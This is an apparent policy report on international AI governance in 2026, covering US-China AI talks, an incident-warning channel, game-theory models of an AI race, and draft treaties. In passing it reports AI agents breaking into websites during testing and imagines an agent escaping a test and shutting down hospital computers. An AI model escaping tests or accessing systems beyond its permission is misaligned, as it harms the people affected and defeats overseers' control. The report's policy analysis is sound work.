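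More than 200 prominent people signed, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. Some senior staff of AI companies also signed, including OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. At the time, Semafor thought the United States and China were unlikely to enact red lines. With less than a month of 2026 left, governments had not agreed on any, so the forecast looks sound. The campaign may still have shaped what followed, since both it and the Call for Control look for points beyond which states must respond. The leaders proposed that the response be a meeting, rather than the prohibition the campaigners wanted.

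The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, added their own declaration on 27 March 2026. Its signatories include Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia and Gro Harlem Brundtland of Norway. It called for an essential role for the United Nations and a more inclusive global dialogue. The Elders also wanted "AI safety" to cover social, political and economic effects, because the harms often fall hardest on the most vulnerable. A wider agenda might win over governments that suspect that "safety" is a rich country's concern, but it would make a treaty harder to finish.

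### Why would AI companies want an international body?

The companies' position has changed. Altman and Amodei did not sign the red lines call when it appeared, although both had supported an earlier, non-binding statement on AI risk. Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* suggested that this was because large developers prefer voluntary promises, which let them look responsible without giving up control. In June 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported an international body. Their chief executives made a similar case to the Security Council in September, and the companies signed the Paris Call in November.

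A sceptic could say all of this is consistent with Datamation's explanation. Each step committed the companies to little, because the international body does not exist and the Paris Call has no penalties. Calling for global rules can even delay national ones, if governments wait for an agreement that the companies know is years away. Anthropic also kept Mythos 5.1 from British testers three weeks before Amodei asked the Security Council for common testing standards.

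The evidence is mixed. Pressure from the White House may explain the Mythos decision. But companies that fear competitors also have a sincere reason to want international rules, since a laboratory that slows down alone may fall behind. Public statements are not enough to distinguish these motives. A better test would be whether the companies accept a burdensome duty, such as giving outside testers a right of access that the companies cannot later withdraw.

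### How the proposals differ

The table compares the main proposals. A dash means that no details are available.

| Proposal | Would it bind? | Whom would it cover? | Who would check? | Would it slow development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | No, though a later institution might have legal powers | Companies, governments and UN members | Independent evaluators, and perhaps the new institution | Not directly; testing could delay some releases |
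| Framework convention (Singapore) | Yes, for states that ratify it | Those states, and companies through national law | Perhaps a new technical institution | Singapore considers a halt too late |
| Common legal framework (Türkiye) | Probably | — | — | — |
| Manchester Compact (Britain) | Probably not | G20 members | Independent bodies, not yet named | No limit announced |
| Paris Call (France) | No | The governments and companies that sign | National authorities and outside evaluators | Not directly; developers must be able to shut models down |
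| UN framework (Guterres) | Undecided | UN members | Independent overseers | He favours "responsible pacing" |
| Red lines (campaigners) | Yes | States, and developers through them | Left to the negotiators | It would stop certain uses and behaviours |

No government in the table has asked for a general pause, and The Straits Times noted that the Call does not openly suggest even a slowdown. Required testing could still slow a company that fails the test, but only if someone has the power to hold back its model, and the proposals are vaguest about that power.

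The proposals overlap most on incident reporting. It appears in the Call, the Paris Call, Burnham's themes and Guterres's request in Barbados. It doesn't require a capability threshold or a right to inspect laboratories, so governments could start with it while they argue about the rest. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the companies behind the summer's best-known break-ins, are all American, so a reporting system without the United States would depend on what those companies chose to disclose or what other governments could make them disclose.

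## Could the United States and China agree to binding limits?

Limits on frontier models would achieve little without the United States and China, where the leading developers are based. In 2026 the two governments agreed to talk about the risks of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, but they did not agree to limit anything their companies build.

### From Beijing to Washington

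Officials from the two countries held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. China used them to object to American restrictions on its AI industry, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Six months later, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that China confirmed within days that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI, and that both governments worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing the technology. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the two governments still had no firm date by late July.

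US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who already led the trade talks, took on the AI dialogue as well. Their teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. The Chinese commerce ministry counts part of that meeting as the dialogue's first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Neither man runs a body that tests AI models. Because AI now falls under the same mechanism as tariffs, a trade dispute could easily hold up the AI talks.

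Xi then visited Washington, and both governments published what the leaders had agreed. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese foreign ministry listed the same two items among eight results. Each government used its own wording, and neither has published a signed agreement, so these look like political undertakings rather than a treaty.

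The United States and China gave different accounts of what they had agreed to call the technology. The White House said both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence". The Chinese ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and it has continued to use "AI".

### What would count as an incident?

Suppose an AI agent built by an American company escapes from a test and begins shutting down computers in a hospital in Chengdu. Chinese officials see what looks like an attack from the United States. A call from Washington within the hour might persuade them that it was an accident. For Washington to make that call, the company must notice the escape and tell its government, and an American official must judge it serious enough to report. An official in Beijing must then answer.

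None of these steps is in place, as far as the published record shows. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents qualify or what should follow an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

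Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US government broadcaster VOA that both countries would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. The American practices issued in October 2026 only recommend such reporting. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold, and specialists already differ on where it should be. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an agent accessing websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital.

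The two tests would differ in real cases. After June's break-in at an Australian government website, OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached records about individual patients. If the site had been Chinese, Triolo's test would have required a warning, but Chan's probably would not. A low threshold produces many calls about trivial break-ins, which officials may start to ignore, but a high one leaves the other side to discover smaller incidents itself and guess at the motive.

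The government receiving a warning also has to believe it. A government that launched a cyberattack on purpose could use the channel to call it an accident. Even an honest government may hesitate to reveal what its most advanced model did, or how, because the information could help a rival.

Some of China's ambitions for the channel go further than anything Washington has published. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by the Chinese state broadcaster, drew on conversations with people involved in the negotiations. It called for the two sides to define a "major risk" and then settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it fails to report them. A rule with consequences for failing to report would come close to a legal duty. But the post is not an official proposal, and China has not published one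 in these terms.

Direct lines between the two countries have a poor record. In 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing was more hopeful about the new channel, because it depends on the governments recognising a shared weakness and does not require them to trust each other first. He is right that it needs less trust than a limit on development would, but it still needs a named person at each end.

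### Did the dialogue meet in November?

There is no public confirmation that the November round of US-China AI talks took place. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, said the two sides had set it for 27 November, but no other account has corroborated this. Three days before that date, Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, still described the round as due that month and suggested that it cover what developers must do before releasing a system.

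By early December neither government had announced that the round had taken place or that they had agreed on incident triggers, contacts or deadlines. Officials may have met privately or postponed the round. In September the Chinese commerce ministry announced the first session within days, so a week of silence is a mildly bad sign, though it doesn't prove that the talks have failed. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

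In a speech on 10 November, Bessent had said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The Russian state news agency Sputnik quoted the speech in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such an exchange would be close to what the Network does, and would give China its first regular discussions with the American government on how to evaluate a model. EconoTimes noted that China's summary of the dialogue did not mention testing.

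### The understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

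His two descriptions differ in scope. One would require humans to take part in every military decision, so a drone could not choose its own target. The other would require them to take part only in launching a major operation, so a general could approve an offensive and then let thousands of drones choose their own targets. The narrower requirement is more consistent with the United States' opposition to binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva that same week.

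No written statement released after the talks includes the understanding, VOA reported. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", but does not mention military decisions. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the understanding, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

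Bessent may well have reported the conversation accurately, since Xi had accepted a similar principle for nuclear weapons two years earlier and there is no report of China contradicting the American account. But only the American side has described the promise, and only in an interview, so there is very little to hold China to.

Human involvement can also mean little in practice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. He warned that commanders without clear limits could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war. An officer with ten seconds to approve a strike satisfies the wording of the understanding but may have no influence on the decision.

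| Point | American record | Chinese record |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | White House fact sheet, September | Foreign ministry statement, September |
| Channel for AI incidents | White House fact sheet, September | Foreign ministry statement, September |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent's speech, as an expectation | Not in the public summary |
| AI to remain under human control | Bessent's speech, as a topic for the dialogue | Official account of Shenzhen, as Xi's appeal |
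| Humans in major military decisions | Bessent's interview only | Not mentioned |
| Incident triggers, contacts and deadlines | None published | None published |

### What each government says about international control

Trump and Kratsios told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States rejects control of AI by any international body. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration had already told officials to use international bodies to promote innovation and resist Chinese influence.

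The president has also rejected joint control of AI with China alone. On 29 September, days after Xi left Washington, he said he did not want to govern AI with Xi because it would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese competitors, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：中美11月AI对话可聚焦风险分类分级标准等议题*. In Shenzhen he sounded a little more cautious, calling AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that people had to watch, according to VOA. The administration therefore accepts talks, warnings and exchanges of technical advice with China, so long as none of them restricts an American company.

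China supports international governance in principle and wants the United Nations at its centre. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said in September that the UN should be the "main channel" and that talks with Washington were one useful path among others, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 supports an international AI institution under the UN and opposes technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", a phrase that plainly covers American chip controls. In November 2026 China and the Netherlands also backed a UN role in governing military AI, according to the Egyptian site Elbalad News.

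China is also building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 and 29 countries agreed to establish a year later. Asia Times counted 28 nations, mainly from the global South, that formed AI partnerships with China at the Shanghai conference. These are probably the same countries, excluding China. The organisation has no known power to inspect laboratories or restrict models.

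China supports AI governance, but that does not mean it supports limits on frontier models. It did not sign the Seoul ministers' statement on risk thresholds, and it had not signed the Call for Control when that was launched. It also risks little by praising binding rules at the UN while the United States is certain to block them. A Chinese proposal that named a threshold and applied it to Chinese companies would be much better evidence of support for limits.

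Senior Chinese advisers do not want a slowdown either. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, argued that development matters most and that restrictions should apply only to systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted safety standards and mandatory incident reporting like those in civil aviation. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that both were responding to new appeals for caution from Dario Amodei and Sam Altman. Gao and Gong speak as advisers, not for the government, but their position leaves room for agreement on incident reporting.

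### Chips and copied models

The United States already limits Chinese AI without China's consent by restricting exports of the advanced chips that developers use to train and run frontier models. Chinese companies may buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence, but US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had ordered few because China was trying to build its own chips.

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department introduced a rule aimed at Chinese companies that get around these controls by renting time on chips in data centres abroad. The rule requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. It took effect on the day the two presidents met.

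The rule could matter a great deal. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* adds that the effect depends on how thoroughly Washington enforces the rule. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and on 1 December accused the United States of trying to suppress Chinese AI, Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* reported. Yet in late November China extended its pause on restricting exports of several critical minerals to the United States, so it has not let the chip dispute end the wider trade truce.

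The other dispute is over distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. On 8 September three American agencies, including the NSA, accused six Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware. China called the accusation "groundless". The US Treasury later imposed sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups for alleged theft of trade secrets, an allegation that China's commerce ministry said had no factual basis.

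Both disputes make a treaty harder, because each country could see equal limits as unfair. If the two governments froze frontier development, the United States would keep its lead, and China would be accepting second place while American chip controls continued. If the United States lifted the controls to win China's agreement, it would give up one of its main advantages for a promise that China might break. If the American accusation of distillation is true, however, Chinese developers advance partly by learning from American models, and a pause in the United States would slow them too. That would weaken the common argument that China would race ahead, although a pause would not slow a Chinese laboratory that could make the next advance alone.

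### A race between two countries

A simple game shows why two countries might race even if both would prefer not to, and how a shared danger changes the calculation. Each country chooses to restrain its AI developers or to race, without knowing the other's choice. Each then gets a score that stands for everything its leaders value, such as security and wealth. If both restrain their developers, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

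In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. A country that races scores 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races too. Both countries therefore race and score 1 each, although they would score 3 each if both held back. A promise to hold back does not help unless a country would lose something by breaking it.

Now suppose that if one or both countries race, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that lowers each country's payoff by 20, whoever caused it. The expected loss is 10% of 20, or 2, so each country's payoff falls by 2 in every outcome where at least one of them races.

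| One country's choice | Its rival's choice | Score without the danger | Expected score with the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | Restrain | 3 | 3 |
| Race | Restrain | 4 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Restrain | Race | 0 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Race | Race | 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

The danger makes mutual restraint stable, because racing alone now earns 2 instead of 3 and neither country gains by switching to it. Mutual racing, the worse outcome, is also stable, because a country that stops on its own falls from −1 to −2. Which outcome occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do.

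Let *p* be a country's estimate of the probability that its rival will restrain. Its expected scores are:

- Restrain: 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 2
- Race: 2*p* − 1(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1

Restraint does at least as well as racing when 5*p* − 2 ≥ 3*p* − 1, or *p* ≥ 0.5. A country that is 60% confident that its rival will show restraint expects 1 from restraint and 0.8 from racing. At 40%, it expects 0 from restraint and 0.2 from racing, so it races, even though it fears the disaster and would prefer that both countries show restraint. Inspections could raise that confidence.

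The greater the danger, the less confident a country needs to be that its rival will show restraint before restraint becomes its own best choice. In this game, the required confidence equals 1 divided by the expected loss. If the chance of disaster is 20%, the expected loss is 4, so a country needs to be only 25% confident. At 5%, the expected loss is 1, so restraint only ties with racing even if the rival is certain to show restraint. Below 5%, racing is again always the better choice. A leader who considers AI "almost completely good" may put the risk below 5%, and then no assurance about China would change his choice. His rival could be far more worried but would still have to race, knowing that this leader will.

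These numbers are invented, and small changes to them can reverse the result. If winning alone were worth 6 instead of 4, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did, even with the 10% danger. The game also assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If each created an independent 10% risk, the chance of disaster with both racing would be 19% and the expected loss 3.8. Each country would then get −2.8 if both raced but −2 if it stopped while its rival raced, and restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

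The model also omits much of the actual contest. One of the two countries has a lead and most of the best chips. Companies compete with one another inside each country, and a government that wants restraint has to impose it on them. Restraint comes in degrees, and each side can cheat in secret. The game in the model is played once, whereas real governments meet again and can answer a broken promise by racing the next year. Repetition can sustain cooperation even when racing is the better choice in any single round, provided that each side notices cheating in time and that one year's lead does not decide the contest. In an essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei claimed that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, which suggests that many Americans doubt the last condition.

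### Have rivals made such agreements before?

People who think rivalry rules out a treaty can cite most of what the two governments did in the autumn of 2026. Within a week of the Washington summit, Trump said he did not want to govern AI with Xi. The next meeting coincided with new chip controls. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, believes September's modest results may be close to the most that relations can now support. In his view, China is behind but close enough to think it can catch up, so it has little reason to stop.

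People who think rivals can agree to binding limits usually cite the Cold War. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to nuclear war, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals. Two months later, they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The two rivals did not trust each other, and they went on building weapons and testing them underground. The treaty worked because radioactive fallout harmed people regardless of which country had set off the bomb, and because an explosion in the open air is hard to hide.

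The same history contains warnings. China refused to join the test ban, which it saw as a way for the leading nuclear powers to stay ahead, and exploded its first bomb the next year. It has long declined to join American and Russian nuclear cuts, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. China might treat a freeze on frontier AI the same way. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, then secretly ran a huge programme to make them. Rivals who sign a treaty out of shared fear may still break it if cheating is easy to hide.

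The United States and China still work together to avoid accidents. Their defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). They are also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but disagreements within the American government have slowed it. The chip rule took effect during the Shanghai talks, so rivalry does not prevent practical work on a danger both militaries recognise.

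The Cold War examples are better evidence for narrow agreements than for a cap on AI development. The test ban stopped one dangerous practice but did not end the arms race. Its closest equivalents for AI would be a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, on which the two presidents already agreed in 2024, or a duty to report escaped agents. Both governments could also require their developers to stop models from helping terrorists make biological weapons. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent has suggested runaway agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons as topics for the dialogue. Neither country needs such dangers to stay ahead of the other.

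A binding limit on the training of frontier models is much less likely under the present leaders. The United States would have to give up part of its lead, or China would have to accept that lead, and each would have to believe that the other was complying. A serious accident could change how both governments see the risk, as the Cuban missile crisis did for the United States and the Soviet Union. It could also make agreement harder if each government blamed the other and there was still no one to run the channel for explaining what had happened.

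## What would a workable AI treaty contain?

If a serious accident did change minds in Washington and Beijing, negotiators would need a text quickly. They would have to decide what it regulates, what triggers its obligations, which institution runs it, what penalties follow a breach, how many states must ratify it before it takes effect, and how its terms change as AI improves. Governments' proposals leave nearly all of this open. Researchers' drafts are more detailed, but they differ on how much AI development a treaty should allow.

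### What to regulate, and when duties begin

A treaty could regulate deployment, capabilities, training or chips. Rules on deployment would be the most familiar, because product safety law usually regulates products this way. But rules that start at release would not cover incidents during testing, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Capabilities are closer to what people fear than training compute is. But nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so a rule based on test results takes effect only once the dangerous model exists. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) therefore propose limiting training compute, although they would rather limit capabilities. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit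 that wants to halt the most advanced AI development.

Test results are also an awkward trigger for legal obligations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model which fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one which passes may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon.

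Most of the proposals begin with a compute threshold, because a developer can estimate the compute for a training run before it starts. The thresholds in the review run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. The EU's strictest duties begin at the top of that range. Larkfield, the imaginary London company with a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would exceed all of these thresholds.

A fixed compute threshold becomes looser every year because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that this requirement falls to a third of its previous level each year. On that trend, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years would match roughly what a run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP achieves today. Drafters can lower the threshold regularly, restrict research on algorithms, or accept that permitted models will grow stronger.

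Chips are easier to count than algorithms, and only a few companies make the best chips. The main use of chip controls is to make a limit on training enforceable. They are also blunt, because the chips used to train a frontier model work equally well for answering customers' questions.

### A framework convention with later protocols

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper from a Canadian think tank, proposes a convention to share the benefits of AI, reduce its global risks, and make legitimate decisions about its future. Protocols would turn these aims into duties.

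The most urgent protocol would cover public safety and sort AI systems into four levels. Low-risk systems would need no coordinated international rules. Developers of higher-risk systems would need a licence based on common standards. Only a joint international laboratory could build very high-risk systems, and nobody could build extremely risky ones until adequate safety measures existed. A council would make the political decisions, with a scientific commission to advise it and an agency to set standards and monitor compliance. A core group of states could start, but the protocol is intended to apply to every country eventually.

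The danger is that governments ratify the framework and stop there. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eight of the twenty jurisdictions had negotiated or signed the Council of Europe's convention, but that doing so had not committed any of them to a duty aimed at general-purpose models.

Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, favour a framework convention but accept that many earlier ones have been ineffective. They propose a hybrid that would cover many subjects but contain specific duties from the start wherever states already agree. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Villalobos and Maas would also list the later protocols in the convention itself, with a timetable for negotiating them.

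This reply works only where states agree, which in late 2026 probably means on incident reporting. A hybrid treaty signed now might contain a firm duty to report escaped agents and an empty chapter on thresholds. That would improve on the Council of Europe's convention but would not regulate frontier training.

### An agency that can inspect and pause

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) documents how often the International Atomic Energy Agency comes up as a model for AI. Scholefield and colleagues adapt the idea to institutions that already exist. Under their proposed treaty, developers above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, security against theft, and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

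That would give the institutes a power over developers similar to one that only the EU AI Office has today. The institutes would also need to accept one another's results, because governments may let only their own institute examine a sensitive model closely. Most leading developers are American, so the other members would depend heavily on US CAISI, which has largely stopped publishing its findings.

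The weak point of the nuclear model is that its agency depends on states' consent, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that an AI agency would face similar constraints. Robert Trager and colleagues, whose plan appears in Scholefield and colleagues' review, propose using trade restrictions to address this. Their International AI Organisation would certify states, not companies, and a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states to keep its certificate. The agency would then not need enforcement powers of its own, but its strength would depend on which states' markets took part.

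An agency also needs evidence good enough to justify a pause, but UK AISI has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) propose that developers should have to show that a system is safe before building it. Ideally, developers would explain how the system reaches its conclusions, which Miotti and Wasil concede nobody can yet do. Applied strictly, this rule would halt development rather than just subject it to inspection. Miotti and Wasil want such a halt for private companies above 10²⁴ FLOP, with a single international laboratory continuing the research.

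### A halt to the most advanced training

The MIRI draft of November 2025 is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, until someone knows how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues think that might take decades. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

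To enforce these limits, the parties would move every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors into monitored buildings within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. The draft also restricts research that would make AI more capable or compliance harder to verify.

An executive council would govern the agreement. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and each country could veto the decisions of the agreement's technical body. Penalties would begin with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a party could sabotage or bomb a data centre, and the other parties would agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

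The most common objection is that the two governments would never sign such a treaty, and Scher and colleagues agree that the political will does not exist. They argue that leaders who understood the danger would find the will, since even a 10% chance of human extinction is far above the risks governments accept elsewhere. They also propose proceeding in stages, the first of which include a joint declaration, secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs.

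The first steps look less far-fetched than they did a year ago, because the United States and China have since agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. But a government can agree to such a channel without moving any closer to shutting down its leading industry.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues at length that superintelligence would kill everyone. Another criticism of the plan, made in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), is that the book does much less to show that a treaty is the best remedy or that governments must adopt it now.

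Scher and colleagues argue that waiting would make a halt harder to verify, because chips are spreading and secret data centres may follow. They add that once someone has trained a dangerous model, a treaty must also control its use, which is more intrusive than controlling training. This is a good argument for preparing early, but it justifies an immediate halt only to readers who already think the danger is large and close.

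| | Framework convention | Inspection agency | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it regulates | AI systems by level of risk; also the sharing of benefits | Training of models above a threshold | Training, chips and some research |
| Trigger for duties | Risk levels that a protocol would define | A compute threshold | 10²² FLOP for approval; 10²⁴ FLOP for prohibition |
| Institution | Council, scientific commission, agency and joint laboratory | Network of safety institutes | American and Chinese council with a technical body |
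| Response to a breach | A body to settle disputes | A pause; in Trager's plan, loss of trade | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force |
| How terms change | New protocols | Revision of the threshold | Emergency changes for 30 days, then the council decides |
| Larkfield's training run | A licence, transfer to the joint laboratory, or a ban | Audits, and possibly a pause | Prohibited, at 500 times the limit |

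### What inspection added to earlier treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto throughout its secret weapons programme. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect its companies' secrets. AI companies would raise the same concern.

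The comparison is too pessimistic about AI in one way, because inspectors would have more to look for. A small laboratory can grow a dangerous pathogen, but a frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. This advantage will shrink if better algorithms keep reducing the compute required.

Unlike the biological treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires parties to declare their stocks and factories and let an international organisation inspect them. The inspectors confirmed in 2023 that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed. But inspection is better at exposing cheating than preventing it. Syria joined in 2013, and the organisation's investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017.

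A party to the chemical treaty can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory, and the treaty's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote. Scher and colleagues also propose challenge inspections, but their council must approve each one by consensus, so at the start either China or the United States could veto an inspection of its own data centres. To make up for this, the draft relies on the two countries' intelligence services and the threat of force. Copying the chemical treaty's voting rule would make the draft less dangerous, but then both countries might refuse to sign.

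Chemical weapons were also easier to give up. Many armies had come to see little use for them, and civilian chemical companies could keep operating, whereas a limit on frontier AI would directly restrict AI companies' business. Deleting an AI model is less final than burning nerve agent under supervision, because anyone who holds the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can keep a copy.

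### What the nuclear treaty offered in return

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, five nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament, and everyone could share in peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty entered into force in 1970, about 25 years after the first bombs (McNamara, 2024, *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*). Today it has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and built them too.

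An AI version of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty might ask countries without frontier developers not to build or host unsupervised frontier models. In exchange, they would get access to safe AI and a promise of restraint from the countries leading in AI. Many would be suspicious, because the nuclear powers still have their weapons more than 50 years after that treaty took effect. A believable offer would deliver benefits early, for example by supplying computing power as soon as a country joined.

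McNamara adds that nuclear weapons belong to the military while AI is used throughout society, which makes it harder to agree on which dangers to restrict. McNamara also notes that AI is much easier to copy once someone has paid to develop it. A halt has less room for failure, too. The nuclear treaty survived four more countries acquiring nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence anywhere could be fatal.

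### Why the Montreal Protocol attracted nearly everyone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its parties also had to stop buying those chemicals from countries outside the treaty and, later, stop selling to them. Staying out therefore meant losing customers and suppliers. Almost every country joined, so the parties rarely had to use these trade bans.

Trade was only one reason the ozone treaty succeeded. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) credits clear scientific agreement about the danger, the existence of substitutes, and money and technology for developing countries. The largest producers of ozone-destroying chemicals were also in the treaty from the start, so countries outside it had a great deal to lose. Scientists have no such agreement about the danger of AI, and there is no obvious substitute for a frontier model. AI is also harder to stop at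 a border than a refrigerator, because customers can reach a foreign model through the internet.

### Why some treaties stay small

The economist Scott Barrett studied why most countries join some environmental treaties and only a few join others. No world government can force a state to join or stay, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying in and complying than by leaving. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the same requirement to a pause in AI development.

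In a simple model with ten identical states, a state that restrains itself loses 10 units and gives every state, including itself, 3 units, whether or not they act. A state that acts alone gets 3 − 10 = −7, so none does. If all ten act, each gets 30 − 10 = 20. They would all like that result, but each would prefer that the others restrain themselves while it does not.

Suppose four states sign a treaty and exercise restraint. Each gets 4 × 3 − 10 = 2. If one leaves, the other three would each get only 3 × 3 − 10 = −1 by continuing, so they abandon restraint too and everyone gets 0. Each state therefore stays, because leaving would reduce its payoff from 2 to 0.

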